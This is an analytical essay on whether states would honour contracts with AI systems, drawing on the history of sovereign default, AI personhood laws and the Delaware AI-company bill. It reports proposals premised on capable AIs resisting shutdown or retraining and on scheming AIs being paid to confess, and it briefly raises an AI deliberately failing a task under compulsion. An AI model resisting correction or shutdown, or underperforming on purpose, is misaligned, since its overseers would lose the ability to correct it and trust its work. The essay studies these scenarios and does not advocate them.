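# Sovereign debt, expropriation and whether governments would keep promises to AI systems

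## What it would mean for a state to keep a promise to an AI

Sovereign debt is money a government has borrowed, and expropriation is a government's taking of private property. Both have a long and well-documented history of broken promises, because a government that wants to stop paying its lenders, or to take over a foreign company's mine, seldom faces a court with the power to stop it. Some legal scholars and AI safety researchers have recently proposed that governments let AI systems make contracts and own property. The proposal works only if an AI has reason to believe that the government will honour those contracts when doing so becomes expensive, and the history of debt and expropriation is the best evidence available on whether it would.

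Suppose a government wants a treatment for a disease, and an AI system can find one. The government promises the AI 100 units of computing power a year for twenty years, for the AI's own lawful projects, and the AI hands over the treatment at the start. The government supplies the computing power for five years. Then a war, an electricity shortage or a new administration makes the machines far more valuable to the government for other uses, and it wants them back. Hospitals already have the treatment, and the AI cannot withdraw it. The government still owes the AI 1,500 units over the remaining fifteen years.

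### Three kinds of breach

If the government stops supplying the machines, it breaks its contract. The historical counterpart is sovereign default, in which a state fails to pay its debt on the agreed terms, for example by forcing lenders to accept worse ones.

A state can also fail an AI to which it has promised nothing. Suppose that a drug company had agreed to supply the computing power and stopped after five years. The AI would need a court to enforce the agreement, but judges could turn the case away, or the legislature could release the company from the debt. In the 1780s, several American states similarly let debtors pay in depreciated paper money or delay payment, and the drafters of the federal Constitution responded with a clause forbidding states to pass laws that impair the obligation of contracts. Even when such a law saves the treasury nothing, it benefits debtors, who vote,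 at the expense of creditors, who may live elsewhere.

The AI might instead have collected everything the company owed it and saved the proceeds as money or hardware, which the state then seizes or taxes at 95%. Both are expropriation, which includes seizing property and imposing taxes or rules that remove most of its value. The best-known victims are foreign companies that built mines and oil wells they could not move out of the country.

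These pairings are analogies, and they fit some cases better than others. The idea that a state can substitute one breach for another carries over fairly well. If a government delivers all 100 units in the sixth year and then taxes away 60, it has kept the terms of its contract, but the AI is as badly off as if the supply had fallen to 40. A guarantee against default alone would therefore protect an AI very little.

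### How creditors describe a broken promise

A state repudiates a debt when it denies that it owes anything, whereas in an ordinary default it may admit the debt but pay late or pay less. Mississippi repudiated some of its bonds in 1842, arguing that officials had sold them unlawfully. A state repudiating a promise to an AI would most obviously argue that no contract ever existed, because an AI cannot be a party to one.

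The haircut is the share of a claim's value that creditors lose. If the government cuts the supply from 100 units a year to 40 for the remaining fifteen years, the haircut is 60%. Delay can also cause a haircut. Suppose the government supplies nothing for five years, then delivers all 1,500 units over the next fifteen. If the AI values computing power a year from now at 1/1.1 of the same computing power today, each delivery is worth 1/1.1⁵, or about 0.62, of what it was worth before, so the haircut is 38%. An AI indifferent to timing would lose nothing, and an AI that expected its developer to replace it within five years would lose everything.

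The unit of payment is another weak point. A government that owes its own currency can print more of it and repay lenders in money that buys less. A government that owes computing power could similarly deliver less value by supplying old, slow machines if the contract fixed only their number. If the contract instead fixed the amount of calculation, falling hardware costs could make the promise cheaper to keep each year, which is rare for a long-term promise.

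Creditors also care whether a state is unable or unwilling to pay. In the computing example, a government whose data centres have burned down cannot keep its promise, while one that has the machines but prefers to run something else on them is unwilling to. With money the line is blurry, because what a state can pay depends on how much it chooses to tax and to cut spending. A court counts and divides a bankrupt company's assets, but no such court exists for states, so lenders have to judge a state's willingness to pay for themselves, often from its finance ministry's own account of its troubles. An AI might find this judgement somewhat easier, because data centres are harder to hide than budget priorities, though a government that classified its computing as a military secret would remove that advantage.

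Sovereign immunity limits anyone's power to sue a state or seize its property, in its own courts or another state's. Governments often waive it, by statute or in a contract, because few people would do business with them otherwise. A legislature that waives immunity by statute can later narrow the waiver.

### Why anyone would promise an AI anything

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein start from the present arrangement, in which companies own their AI systems and have strong reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from theirs. A capable AI with such goals has reason to resist, and in their game-theoretic model each side does best by trying to disable the other. They argue that if AIs had rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over injuries, both sides would gain more from peaceful trade than from conflict.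 Their example is trading computing power for the cure to a deadly cancer. The twenty-year promise is a longer and more exposed version of that trade. They include property rights because contracts would be worthless to AIs that could not keep what they earned. Owning property would also make it possible to punish an AI, since a fine cannot deter one that has nothing to lose.

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a narrower bargain proposed by other researchers, who would offer a scheming AI money or computing power for turning itself in or handing over evidence of its misbehaviour. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that AIs would be wary of them because developers have a strong incentive to trick their models into confessing. She thinks that legal rights would make deals easier to enforce over time, but that people could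 make deals without such rights.

At least one small deal has gone through on that basis. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the offer more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. Offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to let it take its objection to Fish. The episode is weak evidence about governments, because $4,000 is a small sum and the experimenters had a professional interest in showing that people keep their word to AIs.

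### The legal position in late 2026

An AI system in the United States cannot own property or bring a lawsuit in its own name. Salib and Goldstein describe today's systems as the property of the companies that create them. They call contracts between humans and future, more capable AIs "unenforceable at best" under present law. The owner can forbid any such contract that conflicts with its preferences. A human trustee could hold the claim on the AI's behalf, but the AI would then depend on the trustee as well as on the government.

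An AI lacks legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Humans have it as natural persons and companies have it as juristic persons, a category that Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, trace to Pope Innocent IV's commentary of 1250 on the rights of monasteries. To sell a discovery for computing power, an AI would need only the kind of personhood that companies have, and nobody would have to settle whether it is conscious. Hoel and Aguirre oppose granting even that, because they expect almost any rights for AIs, including the right to run companies without humans, to disempower humans step by step.

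At least four US states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). It describes Tennessee's bill as still pending in June 2026, but FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *HB 849* (2025), shows that it had become law on 28 April.

The statutes differ in ways that would matter to an AI with a contract. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, but preserves the status of companies and other bodies that the state recognised before July 2022. Tennessee's legislature defined the word "person", wherever it appears in the state's code, to exclude AI, software, computer hardware and any type of machine. This implies that any Tennessee statute that gives a right to a "person" now leaves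 AIs out.

Utah's wording is the most thorough. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, and also covers weather, plants and astronomical objects. It defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of "a person other than an individual", so the ban covers what companies have as well as what humans have. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, says in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that courts count as governmental entities, and asks a Utah court to find the law vague and unconstitutional. If that reading is right, a Utah judge could not treat an AI as a party to a contract even if both sides had signed it in good faith. The case was still pending in June 2026.

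Elsewhere the bills have moved slowly. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no enactment in a history that ends on 21 April. In Ohio, Thad Claggett, chairman of the House technology committee, introduced a bill to declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood, according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*. In November 2026, News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reported that his committee had eight AI bills before it and that he considered none of them ready for a vote. The Regulatory Review also counted bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington that all copy their definitions from Utah's law. A Kentucky legislator has requested a similar bill for 2027, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

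Sponsors of bills denying AI personhood give reasons that have little to do with contracts. The Kentucky bill's sponsor wants to stop criminals from blaming their software. Oklahoma's sponsor wants to stop companies from blaming AI for accidents, and he told reporters that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Because these legislators were not considering a trade with an AI that had something valuable to sell, their votes are weak evidence of what a government would do if it badly wanted an AI's discovery. The votes do suggest that few voters would object if the government later broke its promise.

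Delaware is cautiously moving the other way. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), Nay, the head of Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, describe an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage in place of a person. The agent could direct the company to sue, hold and dispose of property, and take on obligations. The company's single member, a person or another company, would have to keep it adequately funded but would not otherwise be liable for its debts.

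Such a company could sign the computing contract, but it would not last long enough to complete it. According to *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm Fasken, individual tests would generally last no more than 24 months, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Officials could suspend a company earlier or ask a court to dissolve it. Fasken likens the member to a shareholder, which suggests that the company's earnings would ultimately belong to the member and that the AI would be a manager with no property of its own.

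The bill is pending, and the legislature returns in January 2027. Legal scholars quoted in WHYY's *Delaware pursues AI-run companies initiative amid reports of agents going rogue* doubt that it settles who would be responsible for harm. James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, has written to Delaware's governor with the same concern and raised the possibility of federal legislation, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

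A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by majority vote whenever it likes. The Regulatory Review therefore overstates the case when it complains that laws against AI personhood close the question permanently because none has an expiry date. A future statute giving AIs the right to contract could be repealed in the same way, and an AI would have to take that into account before it handed over a discovery.

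### Why states are a hard test

A drug company that abandons a twenty-year supply contract can expect a lawsuit, and if it loses and still refuses to pay, officers of the court can take the money from its bank account. No authority has that kind of power over a state. Its courts hear claims against it only as far as its laws allow, and its own officials would have to carry out the judgment.

A state also writes the law that governs its promises. Salib and Goldstein call contracts "the law's fundamental tool for credibly committing to cooperation", and that is right between two private parties, because neither controls the court. When one party is the government, it partly controls that tool. In the sixth year it could avoid its obligations without openly breaching the contract. It could redefine a unit of computing power, tax the deliveries, or copy Tennessee's definition of a person and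 announce that the contract had lapsed because there was no second party.

Economists call a commitment credible when the party receiving the promise has reason to believe it, either because breaking it would leave the promisor worse off than keeping it or because the promisor is unable to break it. Judging by its formal powers, a state seems to meet neither condition. Yet governments have kept paying lenders for long periods when they could have stopped, so something other than legal enforcement must have made paying worthwhile. In the computing case, the government would need a reason to keep its promise that still held in the sixth year, when it had the treatment and the AI had nothing left to withhold.

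## Why a state that cannot be sued might repay to protect its reputation

A government that stops paying its lenders keeps the money it borrowed, along with its ports, mines and tax offices. Since at least the early 1980s, economists have asked why governments repay anyway. One of their earliest answers is that a government that defaults will need to borrow again and find nobody willing to lend. An AI could rely on the same motive in the sixth year of its computing contract if the government still wanted something from it.

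Lenders have more legal recourse against states than they once did. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* reviews three decades of change away from "absolute" sovereign immunity. Collecting is still hard, though, and reputation theorists simplify by assuming that lenders cannot legally enforce any repayment, then ask whether the state would still pay.

### Borrowing in bad years and repaying in good ones

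Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, studied this question after poorer countries' long-term debt to private lenders had grown from $32 billion to $161 billion in six years. They begin with a government that plans to borrow for a while and then never again. It will accept money as long as new loans exceed repayments and refuse to pay in the first year they do not, so lenders who foresee this will lend it nothing.

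Most countries are not in that position, because they have good and bad years and expect more of both. Suppose a country's harvest alternates between 80 and 120 units a year. If the government borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 20 in each good one, people can consume 100 every year, ignoring interest for now. They prefer this because losing 20 units in a bad year hurts more than gaining 20 in a good year helps. The size of the benefit depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. On the common assumption that a 10% rise in consumption matters equally to rich and poor, alternating between 80 and 120 is about as good as a steady 98. Credit is then worth about 2 units a year to this country, if it has no other way of evening out its income.

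In a good year, when repayment falls due, the government could spend 120 by defaulting. Eaton and Gersovitz assume that lenders would then never lend to it again. Economists call the period in which a defaulter cannot borrow "market exclusion", and here it is permanent. The government weighs one year of extra spending against having no loan in every future bad year.

Let L be the yearly loss from exclusion, D the debt due now, and r the yearly rate at which the government discounts the future. A loss of L next year counts as L/(1+r) today, a loss the year after as L/(1+r)², and so on. The whole endless series adds up to L/r. In simplified form, the government repays if

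L / r > D.

This formula compares sums of money, while Eaton and Gersovitz compare levels of wellbeing, but the trade-off is the same. If L = 2 and D = 30, future credit is worth 40 today at a discount rate of 5%, so the government repays. At 20% it is worth only 10, so the government defaults. The decision changes at a rate of about 6.7%. A government might discount the future as steeply as 20% because it is fighting a war or expects to be out of office in two years.

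The length of the exclusion matters as much as the government's patience. If lenders come back after eight years, the losses, discounted at 5%, add up to about 12.9, and a government that would have repaid 30 under permanent exclusion would default. Lenders would have to stay away for 29 years to make repayment worthwhile.

The formula also gives lenders a limit. At 5% they can safely lend this country up to 40, because beyond that point it gains by defaulting. Eaton and Gersovitz call this limit the credit ceiling, and they cite evidence that banks set such "country limits". Surprisingly, countries with unstable incomes can borrow more. If the harvest swings between 60 and 140, credit is worth about 8.3 units a year, and the ceiling rises from 40 to about 167. A country that faced famine without loans could safely borrow almost any amount. A country growing steadily richer is a worse risk,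 because it may never need to borrow again after it repays.

If harvests were predictable, lenders who knew the borrower well would never lend above the ceiling, and no borrower would default. But harvests are uncertain, and a repayment may fall due in the third bad year in a row, when the borrower can least spare the money. Lenders can respond by lending very little, by charging more to cover the defaults they expect, or by postponing payment until income recovers. Postponement works only if lenders can tell bad luck from bad management. Charging a defaulter a higher interest rate does not deter default, since a government that does not intend to pay has no reason to care about the rate.

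### Keeping the repayment and saving it

The argument so far assumes that a defaulter has no good substitute for loans. Eaton and Gersovitz considered substitutes such as holding reserves or building irrigation dams, but judged that being shut out of borrowing would still hurt a government. They thought that creditors might seize its deposits abroad and that it might have to fall back on gold, which earns no interest.

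Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, concluded that under fairly general conditions, losing access to new loans would not hurt a defaulting country enough to support any lending at all. Their proof has three premises. Losing that access is the only penalty for default. A defaulter can still save money or buy insurance abroad, at market prices, from banks and insurers who keep their word. And a country's debt can never exceed the value today of all its future income, which is a finite sum.

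Adding interest to the harvest example shows how the proof works. The government borrows 20 in a bad year at 5% and owes 21 in the next good year. If it always repays, the country consumes 99 in good years and 100 in bad ones. Suppose that in one good year the government refuses to pay. It puts 20 of the 120 harvest in a foreign bank, and the country consumes 100. The next harvest is 80, but the deposit has grown to 21, so the country consumes 101. In the following good year the government deposits 20 again. By defaulting once, the government lets the country consume one more unit every year from then on, and it never needs another loan.

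Bulow and Rogoff show that any path of borrowing reaches a date when the government would do better to default. That is the date when the debt, adjusted for interest, is largest. From then on, the government is on balance paying its lenders back. It could instead default and put those payments into a savings account, which would cover everything it had planned to spend, with something left over. Lenders know that such a date must come, so they refuse to lend in the first place, and no debt is the only outcome consistent with everyone's reasoning.

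When bad years come at random, a run of them could empty the account, so the proof requires insurance as well as saving. In good years the government pays a foreign insurer, and in bad years the insurer pays the government. Because the government pays first, the insurer doesn't need to trust it, and a reputation for default does no harm.

In a small model that Cole and Kehoe published in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review* in 1997, a government borrows to invest and can save with "Swiss bankers", who always honour their contracts. The government gains by defaulting, however patient it is. In the formula, L has fallen to zero or below, so a smaller r does not make L/r larger.

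Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lenders must be relying on direct sanctions, and they modelled the resulting bargaining separately in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (1989). Their logic is sound, so anyone who thinks reputation explains repayment has to reject one of their premises. The premise that a government can keep its savings safe abroad after defaulting can be challenged on the facts. In late 1979 banks impounded Iranian deposits to offset what Iran owed them, as Eaton and Gersovitz noted at the time. But a government might keep its savings in a bank it owes nothing, or in a country that has no dispute with it.

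### Lenders who cannot be trusted either

Bulow and Rogoff assume that a government can break its promises but its bankers cannot. Kletzer and Wright (1995), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, drop the assumption about bankers. In their model no outside authority enforces promises, so a banker can refuse to return a deposit as easily as a government can refuse to repay a loan, and a government that defaults has nowhere safe to put its money.

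A government that defaults might still look for a new lender, but Kletzer and Wright explain why a new lender would stay away. Suppose a government defaults on bank A, and bank B offers to help it through bad years on easier terms. B pays out first and expects to collect later. When the time to collect comes, A offers the government a fresh start in return for a payment slightly smaller than the one it owes B. The government does better by accepting, so it cheats B too. B can work this out in advance and never makes the loan. Other lenders "cheat a cheater" because they profit from it, so the argument doesn't require solidarity among banks. Kletzer and Wright point to similar behaviour among the Maghribi traders of the late medieval period.

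Kletzer and Wright also object to permanent exclusion on grounds separate from Bulow and Rogoff's argument. A lender who refuses forever to deal with a defaulter gives up profitable business, so both sides would gain by dropping the threat. In their model, lenders stop paying the borrower only until it makes a payment large enough to give them all the gains from resuming. In one of their examples, the stoppage lasts a single period unless the borrower refuses a second time. This fits the history they cite, in which most defaults ended in renegotiation. It also complicates the calculation with eight years of exclusion, because a short exclusion can still be costly if the government has to accept harsh terms to end it.

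The model works only if the parties are patient enough. Its premise fits governments and other lenders that no court can reach much better than it fits commercial banks, since a bank that kept a customer's deposit would face a court in its own country. The evidence on whether rival lenders stay away is mixed. Eaton and Gersovitz cite a study that found the United States struggled to enforce a credit embargo against Chile in 1970–72. As Chile's economy worsened, however, it reportedly could not get help even from the Soviet Union until the World Bank had reopened credit to Chile.

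In this theory, nobody can enforce written contracts, so they serve as public notices from which other lenders learn who is already dealing with whom.

### Losing the trust of other partners

Cole and Kehoe accept that a government that defaults can still save safely abroad, but they reject the premise that it loses only its access to loans. Governments also hire workers, sign treaties and negotiate with oil companies, and the people they deal with may notice a default.

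Their model adds skilled workers whom the government hires every year and pays after they have done the work. Suppose their work is worth 10 units a year to the government and their wages are 8, so it gains 2. The workers refuse to work for a government that has cheated its bankers, and the bankers refuse to lend to one that has cheated its workers, so a government that breaks either promise may as well break both. It would keep the 30 it owes the bankers and this year's wages of 8, but lose 2 a year from next year on. At a discount rate of 5%, the present value of that loss is 40, more than the 38 it would keep, so it pays everyone. At 6%, the present value is about 33, so it pays nobody.

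The condition uses the earlier formula, but L now comes from a different source. Savings abroad can replace a loan but not the workers. Adding a second group of foreign bankers would not help, because it doubles both what the government can steal and what it stands to lose. The other relationship must also have what Cole and Kehoe call enduring benefits. Two countries sharing an oil field may have little reason to behave well once the field is nearly empty, and everyone can foresee that. Building a single space station has the same problem.

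The argument is weakest in explaining why workers should care how the government treats bankers. Cole and Kehoe acknowledge that their model is equally consistent with workers who ignore a default and keep working as long as they themselves are paid, in which case lending cannot be sustained. To explain the link, they use a version in which people think there is a tiny chance that the government is "pathologically honest", meaning that it dislikes breaking any contract. A single breach of any kind proves that it is not. They suggest that the United States might similarly keep a costly fishing treaty with Canada because breaking it could lead Japan to doubt a defence pact. How much a breach damages trust therefore depends on whether onlookers see it as evidence of how the government would treat them.

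### Debt that never has to fall

Bulow and Rogoff's proof depends on there being a date when the debt, adjusted for interest, peaks. *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (Hellwig and Lorenzoni, 2006) describes an economy in which there is no such date.

Suppose the interest rate is 3% and the amount lenders will allow a government to owe also grows by 3% a year. A government that owes 30 this year will owe 30.9 next year, and it can borrow 30.9 to pay. It can do this every year without ever paying lenders anything on balance, so it gains nothing by defaulting. Hellwig and Lorenzoni prove that, where losing the ability to borrow is the only penalty, debt limits give a borrower exactly enough reason to repay if and only if it can roll over its debt in this way.

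Hellwig and Lorenzoni reject Bulow and Rogoff's premise that a country's future income has a finite value today. When income grows as fast as the interest rate, each future year's income is worth as much today as this year's, so the total is infinite. Bulow and Rogoff knew that their assumption excluded such cases. In an earlier version of their paper, quoted by Hellwig and Lorenzoni, they wrote that it rules out "Ponzi"-type contracts.

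Interest rates are this low in the model because nobody can commit to repay, so rates have to fall until borrowers find repaying worthwhile. A small country that borrows at a world rate well above its growth rate cannot count on this. Even in the model, the result is fragile, because the same economy has another equilibrium in which nobody lends. Such debt behaves like unbacked paper money, which people accept only because they expect others to accept it later.

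### Governments that cannot save

The remaining reply to Bulow and Rogoff concerns politics. Their argument requires a defaulter to save in good years and leave the savings untouched. Amador (2004), in *A Political Model Sovereign Debt Repayment*, doubts that politicians would do so. When parties alternate in power, a governing party that expects to lose office knows that the other party will spend whatever it saves, so it spends the money itself and expects its successors to do the same. Without savings to fall back on, politicians will want to borrow again, and they repay so that they can.

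Amador compares such a country to a person who plans every year to start saving next year. Impatience therefore has two opposing effects on repayment. A high discount rate lowers the value of future credit, as in the example at 20%, which encourages default. But a government that cannot save has no substitute for credit, which raises L. Short-lived governments will repay only if the second effect is larger. Aguiar and Amador (2011) use the same succession of incumbents in a model where each one can seize private capital as well as repudiate debt.

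Amador's argument fits countries where power changes hands often and the government has little money in reserve. It does not explain why governments that do manage to save, such as Norway's with its oil fund, would repay.

### When the government can replace the AI

These economists were not writing about AI, but their dispute suggests when reputation would protect an AI. In Bulow and Rogoff's argument, a state can default because a foreign bank can then do what its lenders used to do. A government that breaks its word to an AI will likewise lose only what it cannot get elsewhere. Reputation should therefore protect an AI if the government cannot get the same services from another AI, from a copy of the first one, or by forcing the AI to provide them. Otherwise, the AI needs some other protection.

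At a discount rate of 5%, the fifteen years of deliveries left in the computing example are worth about 1,038 units today. Suppose the AI is expected to keep making discoveries worth 60 units a year more to the government than they cost. Losing those discoveries forever would cost the government 1,200 units, so it keeps its promise. If another AI could do almost as well, and switching cost only 10 units a year, the government would lose only 200 units and would take back the machines.

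The second AI would not need to trust the government, because it could ask for payment in advance, as an insurer collects the premium before promising anything. The government could pay with the computing power it had just withheld from the first AI. It would then need confidence that the second AI would deliver, and AI rights would have the awkward side effect of increasing that confidence. If AIs owned property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, a court could fine them. That would make the second AI a more reliable supplier, much like a Swiss banker, while the government itself remained hard to sue. Kletzer and Wright's reply would no longer apply, because it depends on neither side being able to commit.

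Whoever holds an AI's files may be able to start a new copy from a version saved before the government broke its promise, a problem lenders have never faced. The new copy would not remember the breach and might accept the same offer. A bad reputation harms a government only if others remember what it did, so the AI's protection would depend on whether new copies could check a public record of how the government had treated earlier ones. Kletzer and Wright's idea of the contract as a public notice is useful here, provided that the government cannot edit what the copy reads.

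The third substitute is compulsion. A government can seldom force a foreign bank to lend, but it may be able to have an AI retrained until it works unpaid, or to threaten it with deletion. Under present law the developer owns the AI and could do this without breaking any promise. Compulsion would work less well on tasks where nobody can tell whether the AI is trying. If an AI searching for a new drug found nothing, the government might not be able to tell whether it had failed on purpose.

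Even an AI with no substitute today could have several soon. If a newer system will match it in four years, a government that loses 60 units a year until then loses only about 213 in present value. The AI would be like a lender that can exclude a defaulter for only four years, and the government would have little reason to honour fifteen more years of deliveries.

If Cole and Kehoe are right, a government's concern for its reputation could protect even an AI that it can easily replace. But this would work only if bondholders, foreign governments or contractors treated a broken promise to the AI as a reason to distrust the government themselves, and they might not. A legislature that had already excluded AIs from its definition of "person", as Tennessee's has, could tell its bondholders that the law had never treated machines as creditors, and they might well believe that their own money was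 safe.

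## What states have lost by defaulting

In theory, a state that defaults might lose access to credit, lose the trust of its other partners, or lose very little. Economists can check this against two centuries of defaults.

### How often states default

*This Time is Different* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2008) is a history of external default, which mostly means default on debts owed to foreigners in foreign currency. It covers 66 countries that produce about 90% of the world's output. Defaults came in five waves between 1800 and 2006: during the Napoleonic Wars, from the 1820s to the 1840s, for two decades from the early 1870s, from the Great Depression to the early 1950s, and in the 1980s and 1990s. At times in the second and fourth waves, nearly half of all independent countries were in default. By 2006 Greece had spent about half of its independent history in default, Ecuador 58% and Honduras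 64%.

Some countries that are now rich also defaulted in the past. France defaulted nine times between 1500 and 1800, and its kings often executed major domestic creditors when they did. Spain has defaulted 13 times. Reinhart and Rogoff list the United States, Canada and Denmark among the countries that have never defaulted abroad, but that list leaves out debts under domestic law. They regard the United States as having defaulted on its domestic debt in 1933, when it lowered the gold content of the dollar.

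The newest figures come from the database that the Bank of Canada (2025) keeps with the Bank of England. It counts a government as in default from the time it misses a payment or seeks to renegotiate until it completes a restructuring. On that definition, 86 governments were in default in 2024, down from 92 the year before. They owed $425 billion in defaulted debt, or 0.4% of the world's public debt. Venezuela, Russia, Iraq and Lebanon owed 55% of the defaulted debt. No advanced economy was in default.

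These counts do not separate governments that could not pay from governments that would not. The waves suggest that ability matters a great deal. Reinhart and Rogoff find that defaults rise when commodity prices fall and when the flow of money from the world's financial centres dries up, and dozens of governments are unlikely to have become unwilling to pay in the same year. But governments also chose to borrow heavily while prices were high, so their earlier decisions may be why they cannot pay. Some cases fit neither description, such as Russia's 2022 default on its foreign-currency bonds, which came after Western sanctions kept its payments from reaching investors.

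### What lenders lose and what they earn

A below-market interest rate can cause a haircut, as delay can, even when the government still promises to repay every dollar. Suppose a government owes a bank $100 today and persuades it to accept a new bond that pays $5 a year for ten years and then $100. If investors demand a 10% return from that country, the new bond is worth about $69, a haircut of 31%.

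In *Sovereign Defaults*, Cruces and Trebesch (2011) calculated creditors' losses, or haircuts, in 180 restructurings of government debt to foreign banks and bondholders between 1970 and 2010. The average loss was 37%. It was 24% in the 123 cases where the government only postponed payment, and 65% in the 57 where it also reduced the sum it owed.

American companies that restructured their debts between 1982 and 2005 imposed an average haircut of 64%, according to Moody's figures that Cruces and Trebesch cite. Governments that restructured theirs paid almost two-thirds of what they owed. Cruces and Trebesch find the gap surprising, because courts can enforce a company's debts but could not force these governments to pay. The gap does not prove that states are more honest than companies, since a company usually stops paying when it has little left, while a government can stop long before it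 runs out of people to tax.

The longer record looks much the same. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) examines 327 restructurings since 1815 and finds that the average haircut was around 45% and that the spread of outcomes barely changed over two centuries. About 3% of defaults were full repudiations, all in exceptional circumstances such as wars, revolutions and the break-up of countries. This pattern is consistent with both inability and unwillingness to pay, since a war can destroy the means to pay and a revolution can bring in rulers who think the old debts are not theirs, as the Bolsheviks did when they repudiated the tsar's debts in 1918.

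Graf von Luckner and colleagues also found larger haircuts in poor countries, in long crises and among governments that had only recently begun to borrow from private lenders abroad. The last finding is discouraging for an AI, because any government that signed a contract with one in the near future would be new to that kind of creditor.

Lenders have done well despite defaults. *Sovereign Bonds Since Waterloo* (Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2022) compiles 266,000 monthly prices, covering two centuries up to 2016, for foreign-currency government bonds traded in London and New York. The bonds returned more than 6% a year after inflation, even counting defaults and major wars, which is 3 to 4 percentage points more than safe government bonds. An earlier version put the return at 6.77%, about the same as shares, according to NBER's *Explaining Why Investors Hold Sovereign Bonds with Default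 Risk*. Greece has defaulted seven times since 1826 and Mexico ten, and investors kept lending to such countries because it was profitable.

If one borrower in 25 defaults each year and imposes a 40% haircut, a lender with many borrowers loses 1.6% of its money a year. If it charges everyone 4 percentage points more than a safe bond pays, it still earns 2.4 points more than it would on safe bonds. Lenders therefore don't need governments to keep every promise, as long as they can estimate how often governments will break them and by how much.

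An AI could ask for more to cover the risk in the same way. If it thought there was an even chance that the government would impose a 40% haircut, it could ask for 125 units of computing power a year instead of 100 and expect to receive 100 on average. But an investor can spread the risk across the bonds of dozens of countries, while an AI with one contract would get either 125 or 75. The AI would also need a good estimate of the odds, and there are no data on promises to AIs comparable to the two centuries of data on sovereign debt.

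### How long lenders remember

For about thirty years, most economists who looked for the punishment that Eaton and Gersovitz predicted found little of it. Defaulters often borrowed again within two years. Their spreads, the extra interest a state pays above the rate on a safe bond, were only slightly higher than other countries', by half a percentage point at most in some influential studies. *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (Borensztein and Panizza, 2009) found a larger effect on spreads, but it faded after two years.

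Cruces and Trebesch suspected that these studies had measured default too crudely, by recording only whether a country had defaulted. A government that paid a year late counted the same as one that wiped out 90% of its debt. They compared the spreads of 23 countries that had restructured with those of 24 that had not, between 1993 and 2010. When they recorded default as a yes or no, they got the old result. Spreads were 2.6 percentage points higher in the first year after a restructuring and 1.5 points higher in the second, with no detectable difference after that.

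The effect lasted when measured by the size of the haircut instead. A country that imposed a 40% haircut paid about 2.7 percentage points more in the first year and about 1.3 points more in the fourth and fifth. In the strictest version of the analysis, which accounts for debt, growth, credit ratings and political risk, the extra cost of an average restructuring faded after one year, but countries with larger haircuts were still paying more in the sixth and seventh.

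Governments that imposed larger haircuts were also shut out of credit markets for longer. Cruces and Trebesch counted the years from the final restructuring of a default until the government again borrowed any amount from private foreign lenders. The median was three years and the average 5.1. Governments returned after an average of 2.3 years if their haircuts were below 30%, and 6.1 years if they were above. More than half of those with haircuts above 60% were still shut out after ten years.

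A country that imposes a large haircut is often in worse shape to begin with, so lenders may be avoiding its economy rather than punishing its government. Cruces and Trebesch tried to allow for this, but they say they cannot tell whether their results reflect punishment, reputation or neither. A government that has just shed most of its debt is better able to pay the rest, so lenders who cared only about its ability to pay would charge it less. They charged it more, which suggests that they doubted its willingness to pay and favours the reputation explanation.

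Even so, these penalties alone look too small to explain why countries repay. In the harvest example, credit was worth 2 units a year to the country, and the threat of permanent exclusion would deter it from defaulting on a debt of up to 40 units. If it owed 40 and imposed the average haircut of 37%, it would save about 15 units. Reinhart and Rogoff found that the median default since 1946 lasted three years, and the median wait for new credit afterwards is another three. At a discount rate of 5%, the country would lose about 10 units from six years without credit. Higher spreads would add to that loss, but a government that considered only how its lenders would respond would often be tempted to default.

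If the same pattern held for promises to an AI, a government could cut its computing power from 100 units a year to 80 and expect people to forget within a few years. A cut to 20 would damage the government's reputation for longer. In that case, an AI should worry more about repeated small cuts than about outright repudiation. Graf von Luckner and colleagues found that governments take two restructurings on average to end a default, and that some have taken seven.

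### Whether default makes a country poorer

The larger loss may be to the economy as a whole. Defaults often come with closed banks, failing companies and falling output. Trebesch and Zabel classed defaults as "hard" or "soft" by how the government treated its creditors and how much the creditors lost. Hard defaults were associated with much steeper falls in output, of up to 10%.

It is hard to say how much of such a fall the default caused. Suppose output drops by 8% in the year a government stops paying. If a collapse in the price of the country's exports would have cut output by 6% anyway, the default caused only the remaining 2 points. The export collapse may also have caused the default, and a worse collapse may lead to a harder default. Trebesch and Zabel try to correct for this, but nobody can observe the same country in the same year without its default.

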